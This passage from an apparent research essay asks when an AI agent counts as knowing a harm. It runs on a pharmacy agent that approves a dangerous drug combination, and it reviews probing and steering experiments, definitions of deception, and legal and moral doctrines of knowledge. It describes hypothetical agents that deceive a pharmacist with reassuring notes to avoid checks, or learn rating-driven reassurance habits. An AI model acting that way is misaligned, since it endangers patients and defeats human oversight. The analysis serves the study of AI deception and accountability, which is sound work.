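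A second probe might still find the danger along another direction. Researchers therefore trained a new probe after each projection and repeated the process, risking the removal of other information each time. Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that a proper intervention has to make every successful probe less certain, as long as the probe is a plausible stand-in for how the rest of the model uses the activation. Harding suggests that plausible probes are linear and no larger than they need to be. The intervention also has to leave the activation otherwise unchanged, which is difficult because one activation carries information about many properties. In the pharmacy, the direction that carries the danger might also help to identify clarithromycin as an antibiotic. Removing it could change the note only because the agent could no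 longer identify what the drug was for.

More recent experiments often add a representation or swap it for another. These methods may also have side effects, so a common check is to make an equally large change in a random direction, which should have little effect.

### A definition of belief that includes use

Some researchers include responsiveness to a fact in their definition of belief. Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and two co-authors did so in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper on AI deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates their definition: an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. Both conditions concern behaviour, so investigators can apply them without access to a model's activations.

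Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it knows which. It can defend or retreat. Its opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

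Suppose the opponent attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. A strong one also defends, for 3 points. Since every signaller defends, the opponent learns nothing from a defence, and it does best not to attack because nine signallers out of ten are strong. When the signaller is weak, the opponent falsely believes it is strong. The opponent acts as though it had observed strength, and it would have attacked if it had observed weakness.

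The definition gives a stranger result for the signaller. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that a weak signaller does not believe that it is weak, although it has observed this, because it would have defended whether or not it was weak and so fails the second condition. This is consistent with their account of deception, which requires only that a deceiver not believe the falsehood it spreads. But as an account of what the signaller knows, the definition leaves out the signaller's observation that it is weak.

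In Case 3, the agent also does not believe, under this definition, that the two drugs are dangerous together. Suppose it would hold the order if the order contained a line stating the danger. By approving the order, it acts as though it had observed that the combination is safe, and it would have acted differently if it had observed the danger. The definition therefore attributes to it a false belief that the drugs are safe together, whatever its activations represent. If the agent would approve the order even after reading the warning, the definition attributes to it no belief about the danger either way.

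On this definition, nobody can believe a fact that is represented but unused. The activations still carry information about the danger, but the agent in Case 3 knows no more about it than the agents in Cases 1 and 2. The agent in Case 4 does believe that the danger exists, because it writes the reassuring note and would have written a routine one if it had observed that the drugs were safe.

### Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

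The closest evidence on whether anything like Case 3 occurs in real models comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025). In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they asked whether models that refuse harmful requests represent the harm itself or only the decision to refuse. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, three open models with seven or eight billion weights each.

A model that behaves as intended refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal normally go together. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They averaged the model's activations over the harmful requests it refused, and separately over the harmless requests it accepted. They then checked which average each exception was closer to.

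At the last token of the user's request, the models' representations of harmful requests they accepted mostly resembled those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole input, which comes slightly later because formatting follows the request, they resembled those of accepted harmless requests. Harmless requests that the models refused mostly resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused harmful requests at the second. The models seem to have represented whether a request was harmful at the first position and whether to refuse it at the second.

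Zhao and colleagues tested whether these representations affected the models' behaviour. They subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction", and obtained a "refusal direction" in a similar way at the later token. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

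To test whether the two directions represent the same thing, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as one about how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as expected if the model now represented the request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to represent a judgement about the request.

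These results show that recognising harm and refusing to help are separable inside a model, though they don't show how often one occurs without the other. Zhao and colleagues also built a classifier that uses a model's own representation of harmfulness to detect harmful requests. Of the harmful requests that each model had accepted, the classifier detected 93.9% for Llama 2, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Llama 2 seems to have recognised the harm in most of the requests it accepted, but failed to act on it. Llama 3 and Qwen2 may have failed to recognise the harm in many of theirs, which would make those failures more like Case 1 or Case 2.

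If the model recognised the harm but accepted the request anyway, it may still have used that recognition in its decision. The representation of the harm might have lowered the probability of accepting from 99% to 70%. To count the acceptance as an instance of Case 3, an investigator would have to change the representation during that request and find that the probability stayed the same.

### How strongly represented beliefs affect decisions

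Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, intervened on beliefs about ordinary facts in two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They gave the models questions with two competing answers. One prompt stated that George Auriol worked in London and then asked where he worked, although the model had learned in training that he worked in Paris. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving its final answer.

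Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly the activations during this reasoning represented each answer. They copied each activation into a separate run in which the model was about to describe an unnamed topic, then checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or London. The score for an answer is the share of tested activations that produced it. Without a competing claim in the prompt, Gemma's median score for the answer from its training was 0.45. When the prompt asserted a different answer, that answer scored higher than the one from training by a median of 0.35. In Llama, the answer from training still scored higher, but its lead fell from 0.61 to 0.21.

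To test whether these representations affected the final answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an activation that represented the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly while the model was reasoning, stopping before the final answer. This made the chosen answer less likely relative to the other one in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were strengthening. An intervention with no systematic effect would do this about half the time. A case counted as a success even if the final answer did not change.

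The study is good evidence that models use what they represent when answering a question about it. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues note that a representation can guide the next few words without systematically affecting the final decision. An agent's representation of a danger might similarly shape a sentence of its reasoning but not affect whether it approves the order.

Games with hidden information are a more demanding test, because the player has to decide how to act on a belief that nobody has asked about. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's representation of a hidden feature of a game and compared its choices with those it made when the game really had that feature. The alterations changed the model's choices, but the effects were limited and unreliable, even when an alteration made the belief more accurate.

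The comparison suggests a way to measure how fully an agent uses a fact. Suppose a pharmacy agent approves 97% of orders that combine simvastatin with a harmless antibiotic and 37% of those that combine it with clarithromycin, a difference of 60 percentage points. Suppose investigators then leave clarithromycin in the order but change the agent's representation of the pair from "dangerous" to "harmless", and approvals rise only from 37% to 49%. The representation then accounts for 12 of the 60 points, or a fifth of the difference. The agent may be making little use of what it represents, or the investigators may have found only part of the representation. The same uncertainty applies to the strategic-play experiment.

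*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) extends this kind of test to agents that move around a simple grid. Its experiments alter either the agent's written reasoning or its activations to see how each affects the choice of action. This comparison is useful to an investigator because a fact could affect the written reasoning without affecting the action, or the reverse.

### Six possible combinations

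A fact may or may not be stored in the weights, represented in the activations and used in the act, which gives eight combinations. Two are impossible because, by definition, an agent can use only the facts it represents.

| Stored in the weights | Represented during the act | Used in the act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Case 4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Case 3 |
| Yes | No | No | Case 2 |
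| No | Yes | Yes | An agent reads about the danger in its context and words its note to avoid a check |
| No | Yes | No | An agent reads about the danger but writes the note it would have written anyway |
| No | No | No | Case 1, or an agent with a trained habit that merely looks informed |

The three properties are therefore separate, although the experimental support is better for some rows than for others. Facts supplied by the context can clearly affect behaviour without being in the weights, as when Gemma came to favour an answer that appeared only in the prompt. There is less evidence for stored facts that stay inactive when they matter. The clearest example is the experiment in which "past" appeared in the J-space only when someone had asked when the events happened. For facts that are active but unused, the evidence shows weak use rather than no use. Case 3, where the effect is exactly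 zero, is probably best understood as one end of a scale.

The bottom row includes agents that behave as if they had information they neither store nor represent. The standard example comes from Daniel Dennett and is quoted in Cummins's *Inexplicit Information* (1986). The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for predicting the rival program's play, but that program contained no statement that the queen should come out early.

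Cummins describes several ways this might happen. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare early in a game, the program will reach the queen too soon. Alternatively, its tactics for controlling the centre might be poor, so that good opponents regularly force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. In that case the pattern depends as much on the opponents as on the program.

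Cummins also considers a chess program with an explicit instruction to deploy the queen early. He argues that even this program would not believe it should do so, because carrying out a rule is different from representing it. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, but it has no belief about stretching. According to Cummins, to believe something, a system has to represent it and be able to reason from it and assess it against evidence. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, so it could have beliefs about those.

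Dennett takes a more generous view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a system has a belief if attributing the belief captures a pattern in its behaviour that would otherwise be hard to predict. He accepts that, on this view, a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs.

The pharmacy agent could have a habit like the chess program's. Suppose it received higher ratings during training when pharmacists did not query its decisions, and they most often queried orders with two new drugs. The agent might learn to write "interactions reviewed, no concerns" on every such order, without any information about which drugs are dangerous together. Its note on our patient's order would match the one in Case 4. On Dennett's view, we might even say the agent believes such orders need a reassuring note, but it would not know about the danger to the patient.

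An investigator could detect the habit by varying the orders. An agent that reacts only to two new drugs will also reassure the pharmacist about harmless pairs, and will write a plain note about a dangerous pair if one of the drugs is not new. The notes from the agent in Case 4 should instead depend on whether the pair is dangerous. This test doesn't require access to the activations, and it helps investigators avoid mistaking a bad habit for concealment. The habit is still a serious fault, and because it comes from the agent's training, it would count as an intrinsic reason for the output in DeepMind's sense.

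### Used somewhere, but not on this order

One might object that the table includes a combination that cannot exist. On many theories, a state represents something only if the system uses it, and the agent in Case 3 does not use its supposed representation of the danger. If so, its activations merely carry information, as a tree's rings carry information about its age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) draws this distinction with the same example and limits the kind of representation it discusses to states whose content affects later processing.

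There is good reason for theories to require more than information. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms that shift what they see, who reaches left for an object on the right. Their internal state carries as much information about the object's position as it would without the prisms, because each position still produces a distinct state. Measuring the information therefore cannot show that the person has misrepresented where the object is. To explain the error, we have to consider how the person uses the state to guide their hand.

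Harding proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern should carry information about the property, the system should use that information to perform a task, and the pattern should be able to misrepresent the property. The system uses the information if removing only that information makes it perform worse at the task. Harding offers these criteria as important building blocks for a theory rather than strict conditions.

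In Harding's account, however, a task is a whole set of inputs, and the representation is the pattern of activations across that set. An activation for a single input carries information only relative to a way of reading the entire pattern. A representation can therefore get its content from its use in other cases, as the fuel gauge does when the driver isn't looking at it. Suppose that the pharmacy agent handles 1,000 varied orders for simvastatin and clarithromycin and approves 30% of them. When investigators remove the representation of the danger, it approves 80%. The agent evidently uses the representation when checking orders. On our patient's order, it might approve 97% of the time with or without the representation, perhaps because an unusual layout directs its attention elsewhere. That order would be an example of Case 3.

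Case 3 is harder to defend if removing the representation makes no difference to any order. The agent might still use it to answer direct questions about the drugs. The activations would then represent the danger relative to the task of answering questions, but not relative to the task of checking orders. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general account should not make representation depend on the task in this way. On such an account, using the state to answer questions could be enough to give it its content wherever it occurs. If the agent never used the state for anything, it would not count as a representation on either view, and the agent would belong with Case 2.

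Harding's test also needs adjusting for Case 4, because it requires a decline in performance. If the task is to protect patients, removing the representation of the danger would improve the agent's performance, since its notes would no longer discourage the pharmacist from checking. The agent used the representation, but for a purpose the pharmacy did not want. $U$ avoids this problem by counting any change in the probability of the act.

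### Knowing about a harm and not caring

One objection to the view that an agent acts knowingly only if it uses what it knows is that indifference to a harm would then count as ignorance of it. Suppose the agent in Case 3 represents the danger but approves the order because training has taught it to care only about clearing the queue. The patient's injury has no weight in its decision, so removing the representation would change neither the approval nor the note. $U$ is therefore zero, and if knowledge requires use, the agent did not know about the harm.

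This result is hard to accept. The agent in Case 4 counts as knowing because it deceives the pharmacist, while an agent that is equally willing to injure the patient but doesn't expect anyone to check would count as ignorant. The requirement would excuse the second agent because the harm makes no difference to it.

The requirement also fits badly with DeepMind's purpose in separating misalignment from mistakes, which was to choose countermeasures. Teaching the indifferent agent more about drug interactions would not help, because it already represents the relevant one. A separate interaction checker would stop this order, but the agent would remain indifferent to every harm the checker does not cover.

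An agent's actions depend on what it wants as well as what it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against early forms of dispositionalism. Someone who believes it will rain may still leave their umbrella at home if they enjoy getting wet. The weak signaller in the war game would prefer to retreat, but it wants even more to avoid an attack. In both examples, the agent's preferences keep the belief from having a visible effect, and it would be a mistake to infer that the belief is missing.

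Defenders of the requirement can still cite versions of Case 3 in which the representation has no connection to the process that chooses the output. Investigators could in principle distinguish such a disconnected agent from an indifferent one by changing the agent's goals. Suppose they train a copy of each agent to put patients' safety ahead of speed, using examples unrelated to drug interactions, and then repeat the original test. The table gives invented approval rates.

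| | Danger represented | Representation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agent, original goal | 97% | 97% |
| Indifferent agent, new goal | 14% | 96% |
| Disconnected agent, original goal | 97% | 97% |
| Disconnected agent, new goal | 96% | 96% |

With their original goals, neither agent uses the information about the danger. Once the first agent cares about patients, the same representation prevents most of the approvals, which suggests that the information was already available to its decision. The second agent keeps approving the order because the information does not reach its decision. The test is imperfect because the extra training might create a connection that was missing before. Investigators could reduce this risk by training the copy as little as possible and checking that its representation of the danger has not changed.

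Davidson's distinction helps to explain why the use requirement seemed attractive. It concerns acting *for* a reason, and a reason that had no influence on an action cannot be the reason for it. But a person can act *knowingly* without being influenced by what she knows. Someone who starts a loud motorcycle at five in the morning may know that it will wake the neighbours. She isn't doing it to wake them, and she would start it the same way if the street were empty, but she still wakes them knowingly. In law, too, knowledge generally need not motivate an act for the act to count as knowing.

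An agent's use of a fact is therefore excellent evidence that it knew the fact, but an agent can know a fact without using it. If changing a representation changes what the agent does in a way that makes sense given the fact, the agent had access to that fact. If nothing changes, the investigator still has to find out whether the agent could have taken the danger into account. The indifferent agent could have, so it approved the order knowingly. There is a much stronger case that the disconnected agent made a mistake, because caring about the patient would not have led it to hold the order.

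## How law and moral philosophy treat knowledge that was not in mind

The human pharmacist approves simvastatin with clarithromycin on a busy afternoon a month after her examination, though she would have given the right answer if a colleague had asked her about the pair. Criminal lawyers and moral philosophers argued about people like her long before the same issue arose for language models. Lawyers need to decide whether she acted "knowingly", which can determine what offence, if any, she committed. Philosophers ask whether we can blame her for a harm she did not think of.

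### "Knowingly" in the Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for US state legislatures. Section 2.02 distinguishes four kinds of fault. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is her "conscious object". She acts knowingly with respect to a circumstance if she is aware that it exists, and with respect to a result if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. She is reckless if she "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She is negligent if she should be aware of such a risk and her failure to perceive it is a gross departure from reasonable care.

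The Code separates purpose from knowledge, so a person can cause harm knowingly even if that knowledge did not motivate her, as with the motorcyclist who wakes her neighbours. A man who burns down his warehouse for the insurance money, aware that a watchman inside will almost certainly die, kills him knowingly even if he would have lit the same fire in an empty building.

The Code sets a higher threshold for knowing a result than for knowing a fact. A person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes it is false. To know that her conduct will cause a result, she must be aware that the result is practically certain. Taking simvastatin with clarithromycin makes muscle damage more likely but far from certain, so a pharmacist who dispensed them together while thinking of the danger would knowingly dispense a dangerous combination, but she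 would injure the patient recklessly rather than knowingly.

The busy pharmacist did not have the danger in mind, so her case depends on the meaning of "aware", which the Code does not define. We use the word for both occurrent and dispositional states. A woman can suddenly become aware that she has left her front door unlocked, or be aware of her son's allergy for years. The pharmacist was aware of the danger only in the dispositional sense.

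The wording gives some support to both readings. The drafters used "conscious" in the definition of purpose and "consciously" in the definition of recklessness, but neither word in the definition of knowledge, which suggests that a standing awareness is enough. However, the Code also ranks knowledge above recklessness, so proof of knowledge always suffices where an offence requires only recklessness. If a standing awareness were enough, the pharmacist would meet the more serious standard with respect to the dangerous combination even though she had consciously disregarded nothing, which would be a strange result in a scheme of increasing fault. The definition of negligence describes her more naturally, because it refers to a failure to perceive a risk. The Code's structure therefore seems to favour requiring that the information be present to the mind in some way, but the text doesn't specify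 how.

### Forgotten drugs and knives

English courts have dealt with forgetting more directly, in cases where people carrying something illegal said they had forgotten it. In R v Martindale (1986), the defendant had put cannabis resin in his wallet and the wallet in his pocket. The Court of Appeal held that he possessed the drug even if he no longer remembered it. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, said, "Possession does not depend upon the alleged possessor's powers of memory". He reasoned that courts would otherwise acquit a man with a poor memory and convict a man with a good one.

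Two years later, in *R v McCalla*, the Court of Appeal applied the same rule to weapons. A driver had picked up a cosh, a short club, on a building site, put it in his glove compartment and, he said, forgotten about it for a month. The trial judge told the jury it would be ridiculous if the man's possession came and went as he remembered and forgot the cosh. The Court of Appeal agreed that someone who has a thing still has it until he does something to get rid of it. Lord Justice May added that the driver knew he had the cosh, because he had picked it up himself.

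The rule can be hard on people who had innocent reasons for carrying a blade. George Bayliss laid carpets and vinyl. One night the blade of his usual knife broke, so he finished the job with a lock knife, put it in his belt and forgot about it. The police arrested him in a supermarket the next morning and later found the knife on him, apparently to his surprise. His lawyer argued that he may have forgotten the knife while he was still at home, in which case he never knowingly had it in a public place. Mr Justice Pitchford rejected this argument in the High Court (*Bayliss, R (on the application of) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, 2003), holding that McCalla was binding and that Bayliss still had the knife with him even though he had forgotten it.

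These courts did require knowledge at the beginning. In a 1961 case, the police found three pickaxe handles in the back of a man's van, and he said he didn't know they were there. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove that he knew. Otherwise, someone would commit an offence if an escaping criminal slipped a cosh into his pocket. In *Jolie v R* (2003), Leroy Jolie and others had been starting a car with his kitchen knife after losing the key. Jolie said that they then lost the knife and used scissors, and that he didn't know the knife was under the driver's seat when the police stopped him. The Court of Appeal said that the jury should find possession only if Jolie was aware of the knife during the journey or had himself put it where it was mislaid. The court allowed his appeal because the trial judge's directions had been muddled.

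Forgetting can still matter at a later stage, because a defendant can avoid conviction by proving he had a good reason for carrying the blade. In *Jolie*, the judges accepted that forgetting alone is never a good reason but thought it could be part of one. They gave the example of a parent who buys a kitchen knife, puts it in the glove compartment to keep it away from a child, and forgets to take it out at home. They did not think Parliament had meant to make that parent a criminal the next time she drove the car.

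In these judgments, possession required the person to know about the object when he acquired it or put it where it was. What he knew after that did not matter. Lord Lane said that Martindale remained in possession even if his memory of the cannabis had "disappeared altogether", and a man whose memory of the drug has gone completely has no belief about it, dispositional or occurrent. The judgments are therefore not authority for the view that people know whatever they have stored in memory.

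Treating objects this way makes sense for two reasons. The knife stays in the belt whatever its owner is thinking, and he can use it as soon as he remembers it. Defendants can also easily claim to have forgotten, and prosecutors can rarely disprove the claim. Only the second reason applies to the pharmacist. Her patient came to harm because she approved the order without using her knowledge of drug interactions, not because she had that knowledge.

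### Awareness of a risk

Legal writing about recklessness comes closer to the pharmacist's situation. The legal philosopher Findlay Stark describes a standard account in which a person who takes an unjustified risk is reckless if she is aware of the risk and negligent if she isn't. Most lawyers regard recklessness as more blameworthy, and many offences require it. Some forgetful people are reckless if "aware" includes what a person knows but isn't thinking about, and negligent at most if it doesn't.

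Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan take the strictest position. Simons reports in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* that they think criminal liability should always require conscious awareness of risk. In 2001, though, Ferzan had drawn attention to people whose awareness is conscious but vague. For example, a driver overtakes on a blind bend and thinks "this is dangerous" without thinking of an oncoming lorry or of anyone's death. Ferzan called this opaque recklessness. The driver knows why the manoeuvre is dangerous, but that knowledge is preconscious, meaning that it isn't in consciousness but could readily enter it. The Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness does not clearly cover him, because he has not consciously disregarded any particular risk.

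Ferzan thinks such people are culpable because they consciously choose to do something risky, even if their full understanding of the risk is not conscious. On this view, stored knowledge matters only if the person made such a choice. If the pharmacist had thought "I really shouldn't be approving this one so quickly", her knowledge of the interaction could help to explain what risk she was choosing to take. She had no such thought, so she made no conscious choice that her knowledge could help to explain. Alexander Greenberg, another legal philosopher, objects that Ferzan assumes we can morally assess an action only if the person consciously chose it, which he doubts.

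Stark defends a much broader notion of awareness in *Culpable Carelessness*. According to Sarch's (2017) *Review of Findlay Stark, Culpable Carelessness*, Stark holds that being aware of a risk simply means believing that it exists. He adopts Schwitzgebel's dispositional account of belief, so a person can believe there is a risk while thinking about something else, if she would agree that it exists and behaves as if it does. She is reckless if this belief fails to motivate her because she cares too little about other people.

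Sarch objects that awareness requires more than belief, because nobody can be aware of a danger that does not exist. If a host falsely believes that serving coffee after four in the afternoon endangers his guests, it would be odd to say he is aware of a danger. But Sarch agrees with Stark that the belief involved in awareness may be latent. His objection does not affect the pharmacist's case, because the danger there was real.

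It is unclear whether Stark's account makes the pharmacist aware of the relevant risk. She would have agreed, if asked, that the two drugs are dangerous together. But recklessness depends on the risk of what she was doing, which was approving this order for this patient, and it is much less clear that she believed *this order* was dangerous. She would have said it was if a colleague had pointed to the two names, but she did not act as if it were, and she may have felt no hesitation.

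Stark's account of negligence fits the pharmacist better. He describes negligence as a failure to form a belief. The negligent person has background beliefs and perceptions that could have led her to believe there was a risk, but she doesn't put them together. She is culpable if this happens because of some feature of her character, in circumstances that show too little concern for others. The pharmacist already believed that the drugs are dangerous together, and she could see both names on the screen, but she never concluded that the order was dangerous. Whether she was culpably negligent would depend on why she didn't. On this reading, someone can have dispositional knowledge of a general danger and still be unaware of the particular risk she is taking.

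Greenberg also denies that awareness has to be a conscious event. His example is a driver who changes down a gear as she approaches a roundabout. She does this because she needs to, so she must in some sense be aware that she needs to, but she doesn't normally think the words. Greenberg concludes that the awareness involved in responding to reasons is a standing state, which can affect behaviour without being conscious. Stark and Greenberg agree on this, but differ over why awareness makes a wrongdoer worse. Stark thinks that people who choose to run a risk align themselves with it. Greenberg thinks that people who are aware of a risk have an extra opportunity to respond to it, because nobody can respond to a fact they are unaware of.

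The driver is a good counterexample to the claim that awareness must be conscious. But her knowledge was active at the time, since it made her change gear, so it was occurrent on Bartlett's definition, which equates occurrent states with active ones. The pharmacist's knowledge was not active, so the driver example does not show that the pharmacist was aware in the same way. It is also not obvious that the pharmacist had Greenberg's extra opportunity. She was in a better position than a pharmacist who had never heard of the interaction, because a small prompt would have been enough to make her hold the order, but without that prompt neither of them was going to hold it.

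Greenberg (2026) argues in *Consciousness and Cognitive Mens Rea* that the criminal law should require knowledge, belief and awareness to be conscious, in the sense that the defendant has immediate and authoritative self-knowledge of them. A person normally knows what she believes without studying her own behaviour, and others normally take her word for it. The pharmacist could probably have said straight away that she knew about the interaction, so her general knowledge would pass this test even while she wasn't thinking about it. An AI agent might fail it, because models can be wrong about their own reasoning and it is an open question whether they have this kind of access to their own states.

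Forgetting a danger may be as bad as ignoring it. Antony Duff argues that failing to notice a risk sometimes shows that a person accepts it. For example, a man who violently attacks someone without noticing the obvious danger to life treats the victim's life as unimportant. Greenberg replies that this confuses caring too little with accepting a risk. If a man tells an embarrassing story about his partner and doesn't notice her discomfort, this may show that he cares too little about her feelings in general. It doesn't show that he accepted her discomfort on this occasion, because he could not accept what he had not noticed. Greenberg seems right about acceptance, but Duff is still right that what a person fails to notice can be evidence of what she cares about, so a lapse in attention is not always innocent.

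### Blame when the fact was not in mind

Moral philosophers discuss the same issue as part of the epistemic condition, which is what a person must know or be aware of before we can blame her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the example of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill and makes Mary fall. A first answer is that John is to blame only if he was aware that pressing the button would do this and aware of the action's moral significance. Many philosophers reject one or both requirements. Recent writers who accept them tend to equate awareness with true belief, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, which raises the question of whether the belief has to be occurrent.

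Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen think it does. Zimmerman's best argument is that people cannot set out to heed or ignore a belief that is not occurrent. A pharmacist who thinks "these two are dangerous together" and approves them anyway has defied her own belief. The busy pharmacist did not defy hers, because it did not come to mind. Zimmerman would trace any blame for the injury to an earlier choice she made while thinking it was wrong, such as skipping the interaction check because the queue was long.

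The main objection is that this would excuse too many people. Often there was no such earlier choice, or the person made it without any thought of wrongdoing, and then we have to look for a still earlier one. Zimmerman accepts that people are to blame much less often than we suppose, but critics take this as a reason to doubt the requirement. They can point to a shopkeeper who has overcharged elderly customers for so many years that he no longer thinks about it. The occurrent view excuses him, but he seems no less blameworthy than a beginner whose conscience still troubles him.

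The shopkeeper is the best case for the rival view that a dispositional belief is enough. He knows that he is cheating and would admit it to himself if he stopped to think. But people hold many beliefs that they can hardly ever recall. If a danger is as hard to recall as the words that Tulving and Pearlstone's students missed, blaming a person for not acting on it seems close to blaming her for never having learned it. The shopkeeper's knowledge and the pharmacist's can both be called dispositional, but the shopkeeper uses his every day when he decides which customers to overcharge, even though he doesn't reflect on it.

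Neil Levy has defended two of the three main positions. In *Hard Luck* (2011), he agreed with Zimmerman and Rosen that the belief must be occurrent, but he had dropped that requirement by 2014, in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, he now requires the information to be "personally available", meaning that the person can effortlessly retrieve it for use in reasoning. This includes what the shopkeeper knows about his prices, but excludes facts that a person recalls only after a struggle or a lucky reminder.

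Levy still thinks that consciousness is necessary for responsibility. Patterson (2015), in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, a review of Levy's book, calls this claim the book's "consciousness thesis". Levy relies on the theory of a global workspace in the brain, which also inspired Anthropic's study of the J-space. Information in the workspace is available to many parts of the mind at once, so a person can check it against her other beliefs and values. When she acts on it, the action can reflect what she cares about as a whole. A sleepwalker may drive a car or even attack someone, but he does not check his actions in this way, and Levy thinks we should not blame him.

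The best case for personal availability is that it requires no more than people can reasonably do. Nobody keeps every relevant fact in mind, and competent people rely on facts coming to mind when they are needed. But how easily a person retrieves a fact depends on the prompts she has. A colleague's question would have brought the interaction to the pharmacist's mind at once. The two names on the order did not, although they usually would have. We could say that the danger was available because she retrieves it on most orders of this kind, or that it was unavailable because she did not retrieve it on this one. If we say the second, nothing that a person fails to retrieve was available, and Levy's view becomes the same as the occurrent view. His standard therefore has to refer to what she could retrieve across a range of similar situations, and someone has to choose the range.

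Zimmerman's complaint is the main objection to Levy's view. The pharmacist may have been able to recall the fact easily, but while it was out of mind, she no more chose to ignore it than someone who had never learned it. A defender of Levy can answer that her lapse is still evidence of how she was handling the order, whereas never having learned the fact is not. The lapse may reflect haste, indifference or just bad luck. Each of these views sets a condition that is necessary for blame but not sufficient, so we can excuse anyone who fails it without looking further.

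Some philosophers would abandon this framework. In *Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers (2022) accept that people seem more blameworthy when they are aware that they will harm someone unjustifiably, but argue that consciousness is relevant to responsibility without ever being necessary for it. On this kind of view, we could ask what the pharmacist's conduct revealed about her without settling what was in her mind.

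### Adding up what employees know

In all of these cases one person held the fact, but sometimes several people each hold part of it. Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* summarises the leading American case. On 31 occasions, James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from the bank by cashing two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report any customer's cash transaction over $10,000, but it didn't report these. The bank was guilty only if it had acted knowingly, but the employee who handled a withdrawal might not have known the reporting rule, and others who knew the rule had not seen the withdrawal.

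In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction and approved the trial judge's instruction that the jury treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew. The court reasoned that companies divide their work into small parts, and that what a company knows about an operation is the total of what its employees know about the parts. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that without such a rule, managers could avoid liability by dividing employees into separate units so that none of them knew all the relevant facts.

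The rule is attractive when a company has arranged its own ignorance, but it also covers companies that haven't. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, criticises the law for failing to distinguish corporations that know something from those that were merely negligent in handling information. Adding facts together also doesn't show that anyone has drawn a conclusion from them. One clerk may know the reporting rule and another may know about the withdrawals without anyone concluding that the bank must file a report. Even one person can fail to connect her own beliefs, as David Lewis did.

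Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) describes the doctrine as appearing only sporadically in the case law, and courts have not widely adopted it. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected it for claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, because it would impose liability for less than the knowledge the statute required. Even in the Bank of New England case, the prosecution did not depend only on adding together what different employees knew, since there was also evidence that the bank had been indifferent to its reporting duties.

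A single language model resembles the bank in some ways. Its weights might encode the two facts about the enzyme CYP3A4 separately, without encoding that the two drugs are dangerous together. Under a rule like the First Circuit's, the model would count as knowing about the danger because it has both facts, whereas Audi would say it has only a disposition to believe that the drugs are dangerous together.

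But the comparison is weak where it matters most to the doctrine. Each bank employee knew something in her own right, and the bank could have told her to pass it on. Nothing suggests that one part of a model's weights knows about enzymes and another part about antibiotics. Capable models can also often combine such facts without help, as the spider and ant experiments showed. When a model fails to combine them, its failure is more like the busy pharmacist's than like a failure of communication between departments.

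The doctrine fits systems made of several agents much better. Suppose one agent checks a patient's regular medicines and another checks new prescriptions. The first agent's context window contains only simvastatin, and the second's contains only clarithromycin. Both agents may run on a model that reliably recognises the danger when given the two names together, but neither agent is given both. As in the bank, the missing step is communication, and the system's designer decided what information each agent would receive. If the designer separated the agents to prevent either from noticing dangerous pairs, the rationale for collective knowledge applies fully to the designer. If the separation was only a careless way to save money, Diamantis's objection applies here too, and the failure looks like negligence in handling information.

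### When people say that a machine knew

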